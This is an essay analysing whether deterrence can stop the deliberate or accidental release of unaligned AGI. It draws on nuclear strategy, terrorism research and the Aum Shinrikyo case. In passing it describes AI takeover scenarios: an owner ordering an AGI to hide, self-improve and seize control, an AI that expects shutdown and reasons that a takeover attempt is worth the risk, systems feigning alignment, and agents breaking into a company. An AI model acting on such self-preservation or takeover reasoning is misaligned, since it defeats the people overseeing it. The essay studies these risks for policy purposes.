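# Deterrence and the accidental creation of unaligned AGI

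## The claim and how deterrence works

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that roughly matches or exceeds people's abilities across most tasks. An AGI is unaligned if its goals conflict with what people want. A developer creates an unaligned AGI deliberately if they build or release it knowing that it is unaligned, and accidentally if they build it intending or expecting it to be aligned.

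Deterrence discourages an act by making its likely consequences unwelcome to whoever is considering it. States use it against invasion and nuclear attack, and courts use it against crime. Some people doubt that it can work for AGI. They say a threat may restrain someone who would release an unaligned AGI on purpose, but it will not restrain a developer who believes the system is safe, or the system itself. This doubt supports the much more drastic claim that whoever first gets a trustworthy AGI has to use it to stop everybody else's unsafe projects.

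### The proliferation argument

That drastic claim is the conclusion of the proliferation argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AGI, gave a blunt version of it in 2022, in points 4 to 7 of *AGI Ruin*. Seth Herd, who works on alignment (the problem of giving AI systems goals that people endorse), arrived at a similar place by another road in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, published in 2024. Put together and laid out as premises, the argument runs roughly like this:

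1. The ability to build AGI spreads to ever more groups, including groups with fewer and fewer resources.
2. Unless something stops them, at least one of those groups will build an unaligned AGI, or will order an obedient one to attack everybody else.
3. A single such event could kill everyone or end human control for good, and no defence can be counted on to stop it once it has begun.
4. Agreements and threats cannot keep many AGI projects tolerably safe for long.
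5. A weak AI system, however safe, cannot stop the other projects. Only a powerful one can.
6. So the first group with a powerful aligned AGI must use it to stop unsafe projects, while few others have one.

The step at issue is premise 4, and within it the part about threats.

Yudkowsky writes that graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that AI systems run on, are everywhere, and that researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. He estimates that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to. If all the powerful actors held back together, he argues, they would only delay the danger unless hardware and software progress both stopped completely worldwide. He therefore thinks a "pivotal act" is needed, a single decisive action that prevents anyone else from building an unaligned AGI. His usual example is burning all the GPUs. He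 says he does not advocate this and means it as a mild overestimate of how much power the real act would take.

Herd starts from the more optimistic assumption that alignment works, at least in the sense that AGIs follow their owners' orders. AGIs that can improve themselves then spread among many owners, and Herd describes the result as a Prisoner's Dilemma with many players and one round. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by betraying the others, whatever they do, although all of them would prefer that nobody betray anyone. Repeated play can lead to cooperation, because a player who betrays the others can expect to suffer for it in later rounds. Herd worries that there would be no later rounds, because the first owner to tell an AGI to hide, improve itself and take over would probably win. This is likely to be the most vicious owner, since better people hesitate to give such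 orders.

So the two versions are about different kinds of people. Yudkowsky's culprits are mostly careless. He complains of large, well-equipped actors whose leaders "vocally disdain all talk of AGI safety". Herd's culprit gives an order and gets exactly what he asked for. A claim about accidents can therefore support Yudkowsky's version of premise 4 but has almost no bearing on Herd's.

Neither of them defends the premise with a theory of deterrence. Points 4 to 7 of *AGI Ruin* don't discuss threats. Herd considers the nuclear standoff as a possible counterargument and grants that it resembles the scenario. Humanity has survived it so far, Herd says, "but with only nine participants to date". Herd thinks a handful of superintelligent systems under a few governments might be survivable too, though not indefinitely.

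Eli Tyre comes closer to supplying the missing reasoning, in *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*. On Tyre's analysis the need for a pivotal act depends on whether some form of attack exists that either beats the available defences or lets a slightly smarter side overcome a much better equipped one. Someone must also be able to prepare that attack cheaply or quietly. Tyre expects such an attack to exist, because the attacker picks the battlefield and the defender has to hold all of them. If the conditions fail, though, Tyre allows in a footnote that a network of AI agents might keep order by punishing any member that broke the rules, each of them seeing that it could not overthrow the rest. So threats are not useless in principle here. They lose their grip when an attacker can win outright or get ready unnoticed. Tyre also records a reader's objection, that Russia could choose among many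 ways of attacking Ukraine and still failed to demolish it, and admits to being unsure what to make of it. (Whether the conclusion would follow even from true premises is a separate dispute; *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, for one, rejects the arguments for it as flawed.)

### The basic comparison

Schaub (2009), in *When Is Deterrence Necessary?*, describes deterrence as a demand joined to a threat: refrain from this, or we will use force. Whoever receives it can comply or defy, and compares what to expect from each. Deterrence succeeds when the threat pulls the expected value of defiance below the expected value of compliance. In its barest form, the actor holds back when

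q × S > B

where B is what the actor gains by going ahead instead of holding back, S is the size of the penalty in the same units, and q is the chance, in the actor's own estimate, of suffering it.

Suppose a trader can make $40 million by smuggling advanced chips past an export ban, and the fine is $100 million. If he thinks he has a 30% chance of paying the fine, the expected penalty is $30 million and he smuggles. At 50%, it is $50 million and he doesn't. The break-even probability is the gain (B) divided by the fine (S), or 40%. The government could also leave the chance at 30% and double the fine, which raises the expected penalty to $60 million and in theory deters him even more.

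Real people do not seem to treat q and S alike, even if the two are equivalent on paper. In *Perceptual Deterrence*, Tyler (2024) reviewed the research on crime and concluded that the prospect of punishment frequently shapes behaviour, with its perceived certainty the most important factor. q therefore depends on what a person believes. A trader who wrongly believes that customs officers never open a crate has a q of zero, however many crates the officers open.

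Deterrence also depends on the adversary's attitude to risk. United States Strategic Command's *Deterrence Operations Joint Operating Concept* (2006), a planning document for the American military, warns that uncertainty about the response makes adversaries easier to deter only if they dislike risk. Adversaries who seek risk may see the same uncertainty as an opportunity. American planners had come out of the Cold War assuming that uncertainty made adversaries easier to deter.

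### Punishment, denial and prevention

Deterrence by punishment raises the left side of the inequality by threatening a cost after the act, such as a fine, a prison term or a retaliatory strike. Deterrence by denial lowers the right side by making the act less likely to succeed. If new scanners would catch half of the trader's shipments, his expected gain falls from $40 million to $20 million, and the 30% chance of a fine, which did not stop him before, is now enough to deter him.

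Military planners have to choose how much to spend on denial and how much on punishment. Nakao (2019), in *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment*, studies a defender who divides resources between the two before a war. Spending on denial disrupts the attacker's forces, which makes the defender more likely to beat back the attack. Spending on punishment makes war more harmful to the attacker by threatening damage to civilian life. Strategic Command adds a method that involves no threat, which is to persuade the adversary that holding back will lead to an acceptable outcome.

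Denial can still be useful after it has failed as deterrence. *Beyond deterrence* (2023) observes that the power to deny an opponent its goals influences the opponent's calculation before an attack and also helps to fend off the attack if one comes. The scanner, for example, catches the chips of a trader who had never heard of scanners. It did not deter him, so this is a case of prevention, which stops an act without changing anyone's mind.

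Prevention therefore works even if the person it stops doesn't know about it, fear it or calculate anything, and it works on the foolish as well as the malicious. Withholding chips from a careless laboratory stops it whether or not its staff think their system is dangerous. The burning of GPUs that Yudkowsky describes is an extreme form of prevention. Sabotage can either prevent or deter. It is supposed to act mainly as a deterrent under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed condition in which states hold back from bids for AI dominance because they expect rivals to sabotage them.

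### What a threat needs

The inequality assumes six things about whoever receives the threat, and q × S can affect their decision only if all six are true.

- They are making a choice. Strategic Command lists this among its assumptions: the acts to be deterred come from deliberate and intentional decisions, and "unintended/accidental events" fall outside the concept.

- They foresee that the choice may bring the penalty. In 1966 the economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, wrote that an adversary has to understand which behaviour of his will bring on the violence and which will cause the other side to withhold it. The pain has to look contingent on what he does.

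- They value what the threat would take away. Schelling's threatener needs to know what the adversary treasures and what scares him. This is easy to get wrong. Schaub points out that some leaders start confrontations abroad mainly to hold their own supporters together, and such a leader may shrug off a foreign penalty that would look crushing to an outsider.

- The threatener can identify and reach them. Strategic Command finds this much harder with groups that are not states. It is often unclear who in the group decides, and there are no settled channels for telling them anything.

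- They believe the threat. Nations bluff, and they also make sincere threats and then change their minds, so the hard part, according to Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, is communicating one's own intentions persuasively. Branislav Slantchev's lecture notes *Credible Commitments* give one reason for doubt. A threat costs its maker something only when it fails, because only then does anyone have to carry it out. That makes threats cheap to issue, and gives the other side grounds to suspect that nobody will pay the bill.

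- They expect to be spared if they comply. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, hold that coercion needs credible assurances of restraint as well as credible threats, and that lacking either lowers the odds of success.

People tend to forget the need for assurance, but deterrence depends on how much the act changes the expected penalty. A 50% chance of a fine if he smuggled was enough to deter the smuggler. Now suppose he also thinks there is a 20% chance that corrupt officials will fine him even if he never touches a banned chip. Smuggling then adds only 30 percentage points to his risk, or $30 million in expected fines, which is less than the $40 million he would gain, so he smuggles. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a 2025 essay, describes an AI system in this position. It wants to survive and expects its operators to shut it down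 whatever it does, so even a poor chance of a successful takeover is better than certain defeat.

The list does not require anyone to be wise or decent. Strategic Command thinks truly irrational actors, who choose without regard to outcomes, are extremely rare, but it expects some perfectly calculating actors to be extremely hard to deter because of what they want and how they see the world.

### The nuclear comparison

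Nuclear deterrence meets most of these conditions, which is why it is the first example people use. A government uses a warhead deliberately, knowing what would probably follow. It has cities to lose, its rivals know where those cities are, and the two sides can talk to each other. Nuclear deterrence is weaker on the condition that each side believe the other's threat. Andreas Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* (2026), recalls Schelling's picture of two adversaries in a room full of gasoline, each holding matches. Neither can credibly threaten to strike one, since both would burn.

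Nuclear deterrence is also easier because few states have the weapons. Tyre attributes this to scarce uranium and a difficult development process, which together make it possible to limit the weapons to about nine countries. Tyre sees very little hope that the world could have kept them from spreading or being used if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of metal, two sheets of glass and an electric current. Premise 1 of the proliferation argument is in effect the claim that AGI will end up closer to this easily made bomb than to real nuclear weapons. Each additional armed state can help punish an aggressor, but it is also another actor to identify, reach and convince, and it may fail one of the conditions.

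It is hard to say how much nuclear deterrence has contributed to the peace. Strategic Command concedes that the United States may be unable to tell whether an adversary held back because deterrence worked. The adversary may never have meant to attack. In that case, Schaub notes, the threat was unnecessary or even harmful. Schaub counts it as a harmful error that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba to deter an American attack he believed was coming.

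Accidental nuclear war was always an exception to deterrence. President Kennedy told the United Nations in 1961 that humanity lived under a nuclear sword of Damocles whose thread might be cut "by accident or miscalculation or by madness". The threat of retaliation can't keep a radar from malfunctioning. Better radar, locks on the warheads and a telephone line to the other capital guard against that danger, and they are forms of prevention or good communication rather than deterrence.

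Accidents did enter the theory indirectly, though. Neither man in Schelling's room can credibly threaten to start the fire, but each can make a fire more likely by provoking the other or by miscalculating. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". A leader who understands it may back away from a confrontation because he fears an accident. Although he cannot choose whether an accident happens, he can choose how much risk of one to run, and threats can influence that choice as they can any other.

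Kluth thinks the nuclear metaphors fail for a different reason. The scorpions, prisoners and reckless drivers of Cold War theory all stood for people dealing with a technology that had no aims of its own. An AI model may itself become one of the players, and it may not share the human instinct to avoid catastrophe.

### Three laboratories

Suppose three laboratories have each released an unaligned AGI. The first knew its system was unaligned. The second hoped its system was aligned, but skipped tests that any sensible standard would have required. The third ran all the tests, got clean results and wrongly concluded that its system was aligned.

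Only the first case is deliberate creation. The laboratory that skipped the tests and the one that ran them all both created an unaligned AGI by accident. Skipping the tests was also reckless development, which means going ahead with less care than a stated standard requires, and it would have been reckless even if the system had turned out fine.

A careful laboratory could still be unlucky if Yudkowsky is right that many alignment problems will not appear naturally at safe levels of capability. For example, he expects that only very capable systems will tend to look more aligned than they are in order to deceive their makers. A laboratory could then test its system honestly and thoroughly, see it pass, and still release a disaster. What counts as careless also depends on whose standard applies. Few safety regulators would approve a powerful AGI that could perform a pivotal task with a less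 than fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people, but Yudkowsky writes that he would accept one because he thinks the present course is close to certain death for everyone.

Once the cases are apart, the doubt about deterrence breaks into three claims, which can stand or fall separately.

The first argument is that nobody decides to cause an accident. Nobody at the second or third laboratory chose to cause a catastrophe, so an outcome-based threat, one carried out only if the catastrophe happens, has no such choice to deter. This argument doesn't apply to the malicious laboratory, which did intend a catastrophe.

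The next claim is that threats do not deter an unaligned AGI. It might value nothing that people can threaten, have no reason to believe that people would carry out their threats, or expect them to shut it down however it behaves.

The last claim, by contrast, is that punishing recklessness may close the gap. Although nobody chooses to have an accident, people do choose whether to run the tests. A threat to punish careless conduct, even when no harm follows, could therefore influence that choice at the second laboratory. It would not apply at the third, where there is no careless conduct to punish.

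## Deterring people who would release an unaligned AGI on purpose

People who doubt deterrence usually accept that a threat can restrain someone who intends to release an unaligned AGI. How well the threat works depends on what that person wants from the release.

If a release killed everyone, nobody would be left to punish the culprit. Any threat of punishment therefore applies only to people who are caught while preparing or whose attempt fails. In the inequality q × S > B, q is then the chance of being caught in time, and a culprit who expects to work quickly and quietly will estimate it to be low.

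### What the culprit wants

A government might build an unaligned AGI as a doomsday threat, warning that it will release the system if it is invaded. Nearly all the conditions for deterring such a government hold. It acts deliberately, it can work out how its rivals would react, and it has a country to lose. It also identifies itself, because the threat works only if its enemies know about the system. The main difficulty is timing. Before the system exists, rivals can threaten to impose sanctions or attack the project, but once it exists, an attack may trigger the release. The condition of assurance can also fail. A government that expects an invasion whether or not it gives up the system has little reason to give it up, and a regime that is about to fall anyway loses little more by using it.

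An extorter wants money or some other concession, and wants to survive to benefit from it. He acts deliberately and can foresee the penalty, but he may be hard to find. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the paper that introduced MAIM, warns that investigators may struggle to trace attacks made with AI, which could tempt people who expect to stay anonymous. Still, the extorter has to send a demand and collect a payment, and either may reveal who he is. Governments can also reduce what he stands to gain by refusing to pay. He only needs his victim to believe he has an unaligned AGI, so many such threats would probably be bluffs. An extorter who does have one may be dangerous even if he never intends to release it, because he might keep it partly ready for release to prove that he is serious, and then release it by accident.

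Other people might want machines to replace humanity because they think machines would be worthier successors. If they work in ordinary laboratories, they are easy to find, and they have salaries and reputations to lose. But they may care much less about these than about the succession, and they already know that the release would kill them too, so warning them of this would add nothing. Persuasion might work better, because an unaligned AGI could pursue goals that they would find as worthless as everybody else does.

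A group that wants mass death is the hardest to deter. Its members can choose and can foresee a penalty, but the release would destroy whatever a government could threaten to take from them. Assurance is also useless, because they do not want to be spared. They would hate to fail, so denial is more promising than punishment.

### What research on terrorism found

The closest evidence about people who would release an unaligned AGI on purpose comes from research on terrorists. In *Deterrence and Influence in Counterterrorism*, a RAND Corporation study, Davis and Jenkins (2002) looked for a framework for deterring terrorism at the request of the Pentagon's research agency, but concluded that deterrence was "both too limiting and too naive" for the war on terrorism. They preferred to speak of influence, which ranged from co-opting people to crushing one group as a warning to the next. One of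 their objections was that deterrence requires assuring opponents that they will be spared if they hold back, but al Qaeda knew the United States was trying to eradicate it.

Davis and Jenkins did not conclude that threats were useless. They described a terrorist organisation as a system of leaders, lieutenants, financiers, suppliers, recruiters, foot soldiers and sympathetic governments, and argued that it makes little sense to ask whether the whole system can be deterred. Osama bin Laden might have felt that he had nothing to lose, but some of his financiers had families, fortunes and reputations. Davis and Jenkins also found that people who are willing to die are often unwilling to die in a failed attack. An imperfect defence may therefore deter them if it fails at random, but perhaps not if it has a known gap that they can plan to use.

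Trager and Zagorcheva (2006), in *Deterring Terrorism*, quote the RAND verdict as an example of the pessimism they reject. The disagreement is partly about words, because their definition of deterrence includes denial and threats to a group's political aims, and so covers much of what Davis and Jenkins call influence. Trager and Zagorcheva agree that financiers are sometimes easier to deter than fighters, and they also argue for threatening people early.

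One argument is that somebody who helps with an attack weighs the risk of punishment against the value of a successful attack multiplied by its chance of success. Say a financier values success at 100 units and would lose 50 if the police caught him. Just before an attack that is 90% likely to work, his help is worth 90 to him, so even certain punishment would not stop him. Years earlier, when the plot has only a 10% chance of success, his help is worth 10, and a risk of punishment above 20% would deter him. Early preparations are usually harder to detect, but the police do not have to detect as many of them to deter people from helping.

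Deterrence is more promising if building AGI takes a large data centre, because a group bent on mass death would then need investors, engineers and chip dealers, most of whom would rather stay alive and out of prison. But a dealer in general-purpose chips may not know what the buyer wants them for, and so may not expect a penalty. The group will also need fewer accomplices as AGI becomes cheaper to build (premise 1 of the proliferation argument). Hendrycks and colleagues think one person could cause a loss of control by releasing a capable AI agent without safeguards.

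Trager and Zagorcheva recommend threatening the cause of people who fear neither prison nor death. For example, the United States could tell a group fighting a local war that it will stay out of the war unless the group helps more dangerous terrorists. Similarly, governments could tell people who want machines to succeed humanity that any attempt to force the succession will lead to a ban on advanced AI.

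Trager and Zagorcheva also suggest that a threat can limit violence without ending it. Their example is a 1996 agreement in which the Lebanese movement Hezbollah promised not to attack targets inside Israel, while Israel and its local ally promised not to attack Lebanese civilians. They judged that the agreement had generally held. In July 2006, a few months after their article appeared, Hezbollah raided Israel and a war followed. Ten years of partial restraint are valuable on a violent border, but they would be less valuable if the eventual breach were an irreversible release of an unaligned AGI.

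Another of their proposals transfers badly to AGI for a similar reason. A state that lacks the resources to pursue every violent group can promise to pursue whichever proves most dangerous, which gives each group a reason to be a little less violent than the others. But a group can't moderate the release of an unaligned AGI in this way, because it either releases one or doesn't.

They concede that no threat can deter a highly motivated group whose preferences are exactly opposed to those of the state. They think few groups fit that description, and among the enemies of the United States they name only parts of the al Qaeda network. Such a group may also appear to be deterred while it builds up its strength for a larger attack. The small number of such groups is reassuring in ordinary counterterrorism, but much less so if one group could kill everyone with a single release.

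### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, wanted mass death, and the threat of punishment did not stop it. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, first taught that he and his followers could avert an apocalypse, then that they alone would survive it, and finally that they should cause it. On 20 March 1995, cult members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed at least 13 people.

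Aum did respond to the threat of police action, however. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* draws on a study that included interviews with senior members, some of them on death row. In autumn 1990 the police arrested three of the cult's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, without knowing that Aum was building a chemical weapons plant on the land. Aum took the arrests to mean that a raid was coming and dismantled its chemical and biological weapons facilities, but it revived the biological programme in 1992.

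Fear of getting caught may also have caused Aum's biological weapons to fail. Aum needed a particular bacterium to make botulinum toxin, but it chose not to order it from legitimate culture collections, presumably because investigators could have traced the order. Members instead tried to grow the bacterium from soil they dug up. They produced an estimated 450 metric tons of yellow liquid, sprayed large volumes of it around Tokyo and other targets, and apparently harmed nobody. Bleek thinks the attacks most likely failed because Aum never obtained or isolated the right bacterium.

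For most of this time Aum had little reason to expect punishment. Members murdered a follower who wanted to leave, and later a lawyer, his wife and their one-year-old son. Bleek notes that the lack of consequences emboldened the cult. In June 1994 it released sarin in a residential part of Matsumoto and killed seven people, but the police treated a local resident as a key suspect, according to *Why Couldn’t the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*.

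By March 1995 the police were at last preparing to raid Aum Shinrikyō. Asahara learned of this on 18 March and ordered the sarin attack, probably to cause chaos and avert the raid, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*. He was already almost certain to be punished, so the attack added little to the penalty he could expect. The planned raid may have changed only the date of the attack, since Aum had a Russian helicopter that it reportedly intended to use for an airborne sarin attack later that year (Los Angeles Times, 2001).

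Asahara also seems to have had something to lose. In May the police found him hiding in a secret alcove between two floors of an Aum building, beside a pile of gold bars. He probably wouldn't have hidden if he had been ready to die with everybody else.

So threats did affect Aum, but they were too weak for years, and when they became strong they left the group no way out. Bleek advises responding firmly to small crimes and failed attacks, because they may be early signs of worse ones. Japan had years of such signs, but a group that released an unaligned AGI might give no such warning, because its first attempt could succeed.

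### Keeping dangerous systems from people who cannot be deterred

In 2023 someone set up an AI agent called ChaosGPT and instructed it to cause harm. Hendrycks and colleagues call such demonstrations "impotent", but think they hint at what a more sophisticated agent might attempt if told to "survive and spread". ChaosGPT is poor evidence that many people want a catastrophe, because someone who expects an agent to fail may only be joking or showing off. It is better evidence that such an attempt takes little organisation. Its creator only had to instruct an agent, so there were no financiers or lieutenants to threaten, whereas Aum needed fermenters, trucks and about a dozen people willing to commit crimes.

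Hendrycks and colleagues rely mainly on prevention, not deterrence, to stop such people. Even MAIM, they write, "requires that destabilizing AI capabilities be restricted to rational actors". They consider terrorists and small pariah states less predictable, so they argue that governments should limit what these actors can do by tracking AI chips, guarding the files that contain trained models, and building safeguards against misuse.

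Rationality is a doubtful test of who can be deterred. Trager and Zagorcheva require only that potential gains and losses influence people enough, and Aum met that standard when it dismantled its weapons facilities. By contrast, a perfectly rational group that wanted everyone dead would release an unaligned AGI if it could. A pariah state may be easier to deter than either group, since it has territory and a government to lose. Trager and Zagorcheva expect even highly motivated states to hesitate to sponsor very large attacks, because a powerful victim would probably retaliate in proportion.

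### Passing off a deliberate release as an accident

Suppose governments punish deliberate release severely but forgive accidents because nobody chooses to have one. Anyone who releases an unaligned AGI on purpose could then claim that he meant it to be aligned and that something went wrong in training.

Investigators might find it hard to disprove a developer's claim that he created an unaligned AGI by accident. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are difficult to predict even when the software has no bugs, so a run that saboteurs have ruined may look like bad luck. A system that its own developer spoiled on purpose could look like bad luck too.

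If punishment requires proof of intent, the chance that someone is punished for releasing an unaligned AGI on purpose is the chance that investigators trace the release to him, multiplied by the chance that they can then prove intent. Suppose he gains 40 units from the release and would lose 100 from the penalty, so that a risk of punishment above 40% would deter him. If investigators would trace the release to him 80% of the time but could prove intent in only 40% of those cases, his risk is 32% and he goes ahead.

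If accidents carry a penalty of 30, that penalty applies in the 48% of cases where investigators trace the release to him but cannot prove intent. His expected loss rises by 14.4 units, from 32 to 46.4, which is enough to deter him. Exempting accidents therefore also weakens the deterrence of deliberate acts.

Claiming an accident would be most useful to someone in an ordinary laboratory who wants machines to take over but also wants to protect his career and freedom. He could leave out a safeguard, and his colleagues would assume that he had forgotten it. The excuse would be less useful to an extorter or a government with a doomsday threat, because they have already announced what they might do. A group that wants mass death doesn't need an excuse.

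Punishing accidents may lead people to hide them out of fear. The first death that Aum concealed was an accident, in which a follower drowned during ritual exercises in 1988. Asahara was afraid of attention from the authorities and had the body burned in secret. The cult later killed the dead man's best friend, who had become disillusioned and tried to leave.

Governments could instead require less proof. To deter terrorism with weapons of mass destruction, Davis and Jenkins propose that the United States announce that it will lower its standards of evidence and punish those who merely tolerate the terrorists. Excuses would then be less useful, but innocent people would also be more likely to be punished, so they would gain less by staying innocent. The police in Matsumoto suspected the wrong man even without such a policy.

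Threats can therefore deter deliberate actors only if someone can identify them in time, they have something to lose, and they would be spared punishment if they held back. Most governments, many extorters and most of the people whose help a murderous group would need probably meet these conditions. Threats would not deter someone who wants everybody dead and can act alone, so governments would have to keep that person from getting the system or make sure that the attempt fails.

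## Why threats against a catastrophe barely affect those who cause it by accident

Although nobody chooses the outcome of an accident, the risk usually comes from people's decisions. At a laboratory that builds an unaligned AGI by accident, somebody decided when to launch, how many people would work on testing, and what to do when a test gave a strange result.

A threat to punish developers if they cause a catastrophe arguably has little effect on a developer who is confident that there will be none. Threats can still influence the decisions that lead to accidents, so it is too strong to say that nobody can deter them.

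### How much a threat adds to the value of care

Take a developer who is deciding whether to spend another three months on testing. If there is a disaster, he loses whatever success would have been worth to him, and he may suffer a penalty as well. He will take the extra care if

d × (V + q × S) > C

where V is the value of success, S is the size of the penalty, C is the cost of the care, and q is now the chance that he would suffer the penalty if a disaster happened. The remaining term, d, is the amount by which he thinks the care would reduce the chance of disaster. It multiplies everything in the brackets, including the threat, and it depends on what he believes.

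Suppose success is worth 100 to a developer and extra care costs 5. The care would actually cut the risk of disaster from 10% to 1%, but the developer is overconfident and thinks it would cut the risk from 0.1% to 0.01%. He therefore values that reduction of 0.09 percentage points at only 0.09, and won't pay 5 for it. Now the government announces that anyone who causes a disaster is certain to suffer a penalty of 1,000. This raises the value he puts on care by 0.9, to 0.99, so he still skips it.

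If he had known the true figures, he would have taken care even without a threat. Care costs 5, and it would have made him 9 percentage points less likely to lose his 100, which is worth 9 to him. In this example, the threat is too weak to change the behavior of a developer who is wrong about the risk and unnecessary for one who is right about it.

The second half of that result depends on the numbers. If the care cost 20, a developer with correct beliefs would skip it, because it would save him only 9. The penalty would add 90 to that saving and change his mind. This is the usual reason for making people pay for the accidents they cause. They have a fair idea of how dangerous their work is, but most of the harm falls on others. Outcome-based threats are useful against that kind of carelessness.

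The government could try a bigger penalty. To move the overconfident developer it would need one of about 5,460, or 55 times what success is worth to him, and few companies could pay that. Much larger penalties also have a perverse effect. Above 9,400, a developer who knows the true risk and takes every care will give up the project, because even a 1% chance of the penalty costs more than he can expect to gain. The overconfident developer keeps building until the penalty reaches almost 950,000. (A conduct-based penalty for skipping the tests avoids the problem, because he knows perfectly well whether he ran them.)

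If a laboratory has already run every sensible test, d is zero, and a penalty can influence it only by deterring it from building AGI at all.

A developer can be overconfident without being stupid or callous. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), optimists think companies test and monitor AI well enough to keep it from causing repeated catastrophes. They point out that most predicted dooms, from nuclear power to the Y2K bug, never arrived because people fixed the problems as they came up. They also expect even a very strong AI to need humans to build and control things in the physical world, which would make dangerous attempts easy to stop. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, has said that doom from AI is "a lot less likely" than a nuclear holocaust (Scribner, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026).

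If LeCun is right, a developer who skips an extra precaution may not be making a mistake. But a threat to punish the developer for a catastrophe has the same small effect whether LeCun is right or wrong, because the effect depends on how likely the developer thinks a catastrophe is.

### Disbelief, shared death and the missing punisher

The threat in the example failed because the developer did not believe in the risk. People often run this together with two other failures.

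Threats have little effect partly because the developer would die in the disaster anyway, so the penalty he faces is effectively zero. If he believes in the risk, he already has an excellent reason to be careful, and the threat adds nothing to it. If he doesn't, he discounts the fine just as he discounts the prospect of his own death.

Financial incentives have a similar gap, because investors who care only about their portfolios can ignore any future in which they are dead. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in November 2026, investors pushed the shares 17% above the offer price even though people at the company had warned that AI might kill everyone. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) called this both perverse and sensible, since investors will enjoy their profits if the fears are overblown and nothing will matter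 any more if they are correct.

The other failure is that nobody survives to carry out the punishment, so q is zero. Human extinction would produce both failures, but they can occur separately. An unaligned AGI might take control of the world without killing its developers, who would then be alive but beyond the reach of any court. Or an accident might kill everyone at one laboratory and leave the government intact. Scribner notes that people use "doom" to mean several things, including extinction, the collapse of civilisation and the loss of human control over society. Why a threat fails depends partly on which of these is meant.

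Most accidents short of extinction don't have either of these problems. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's staff survived, as did the courts, customers and Senate that could hold the company to account. Disbelief is still a problem, though it may become less severe. A developer who has seen a small disaster will probably think a larger one more likely, so the same penalty will deter him more.

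The optimists' historical argument is also strongest for accidents of this kind. People fixed the Y2K bug and made nuclear reactors safer because they could find faults and survive mistakes. That record is much weaker evidence about an accident that would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

### Developers who think the risk is large

The argument so far applies to people who underestimate the danger. But some of the people building advanced AI say the danger is large and are building it anyway.

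In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that AI could kill all humans and that he personally put the chance above 10% within a decade, according to CBS News in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Scribner lists estimates from two heads of AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%, and Elon Musk put it at about 20%.

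Some estimates are higher. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the chance of extinction to a coin toss. He was one of twelve current and former laboratory employees interviewed by the non-profit Palisade Research. Palisade found them through its own contacts and many were safety researchers, so the interviews are a poor guide to what the typical employee thinks. The article also reports a broader survey by AI Impacts, in which 1,489 people estimated the chance of extinction or similarly permanent and severe harm to humanity. Their median estimate was 10% and their mean was 18%, but only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts approached replied.

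Paul Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but speaks for himself on this subject. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that in September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. *OpenAI Yönetim Kurulu Üyesinden Korkutan Uyarı* (Webtekno, 2026), a secondhand account in Turkish, gives his estimates at the time as 4% within one year and 15% within three. Two months later he gave a series of lectures, published with an introduction as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026). In them he said the chance of an AI takeover was roughly even if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, though he hopes they will do better than that. He also told his audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them.

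None of these numbers deserves much weight. They refer to different events over different periods, and Geoffrey Hinton, whose estimate is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such a figure is "really just making a wild guess". Some of the speakers may also have commercial motives. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, suspected that some of the warnings could be marketing before the companies sold shares to the public. In the same article, however, Samuel Marks of Anthropic is quoted as writing that more senior employees are generally more concerned, and Coxon as saying he had heard executives express more fear in private than to the press. These are the impressions of two insiders, but if they are accurate, ignorance at the top is not the main problem at Anthropic.

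A laboratory can also believe that the risk over a decade is large but that the risk from its next release is small. Hubinger said in a follow-up that current models pose a low risk, and that he worries about superintelligence that emerges when AI systems improve themselves. Suppose a laboratory thinks its releases over the next ten years carry a total risk of 10%, spread evenly over 40 of them. Each release then carries a risk of about 0.26%. Extra care that removed nine-tenths of that risk would be worth only about 2.6 to the laboratory, even with the certain penalty of 1,000, so care that costs 5 would still look like a waste of money. The risk would probably be concentrated in the later, more capable systems, though, and the laboratory might not notice when it reached them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has written that it is getting harder to tell exactly how capable AI is.

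According to Coxon, people at Anthropic understand the stakes but carry on because they expect nobody else to act responsibly, and so feel that they have to build AGI first. Suppose a laboratory puts the chance of disaster at 15% if it wins the race and 25% if a rival does. By its own estimate, it makes the world safer by competing. The threat of a penalty for causing a disaster might persuade it to drop out, but if the rival is less deterred and stays in, the risk rises to 25%.

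Irving doesn't accept this excuse. According to SMARTmania, he thinks companies exaggerate how much this is purely a coordination problem, and that they could stop unilaterally. The excuse also depends on judging whose AI would be safer, and each laboratory judges in its own favour.

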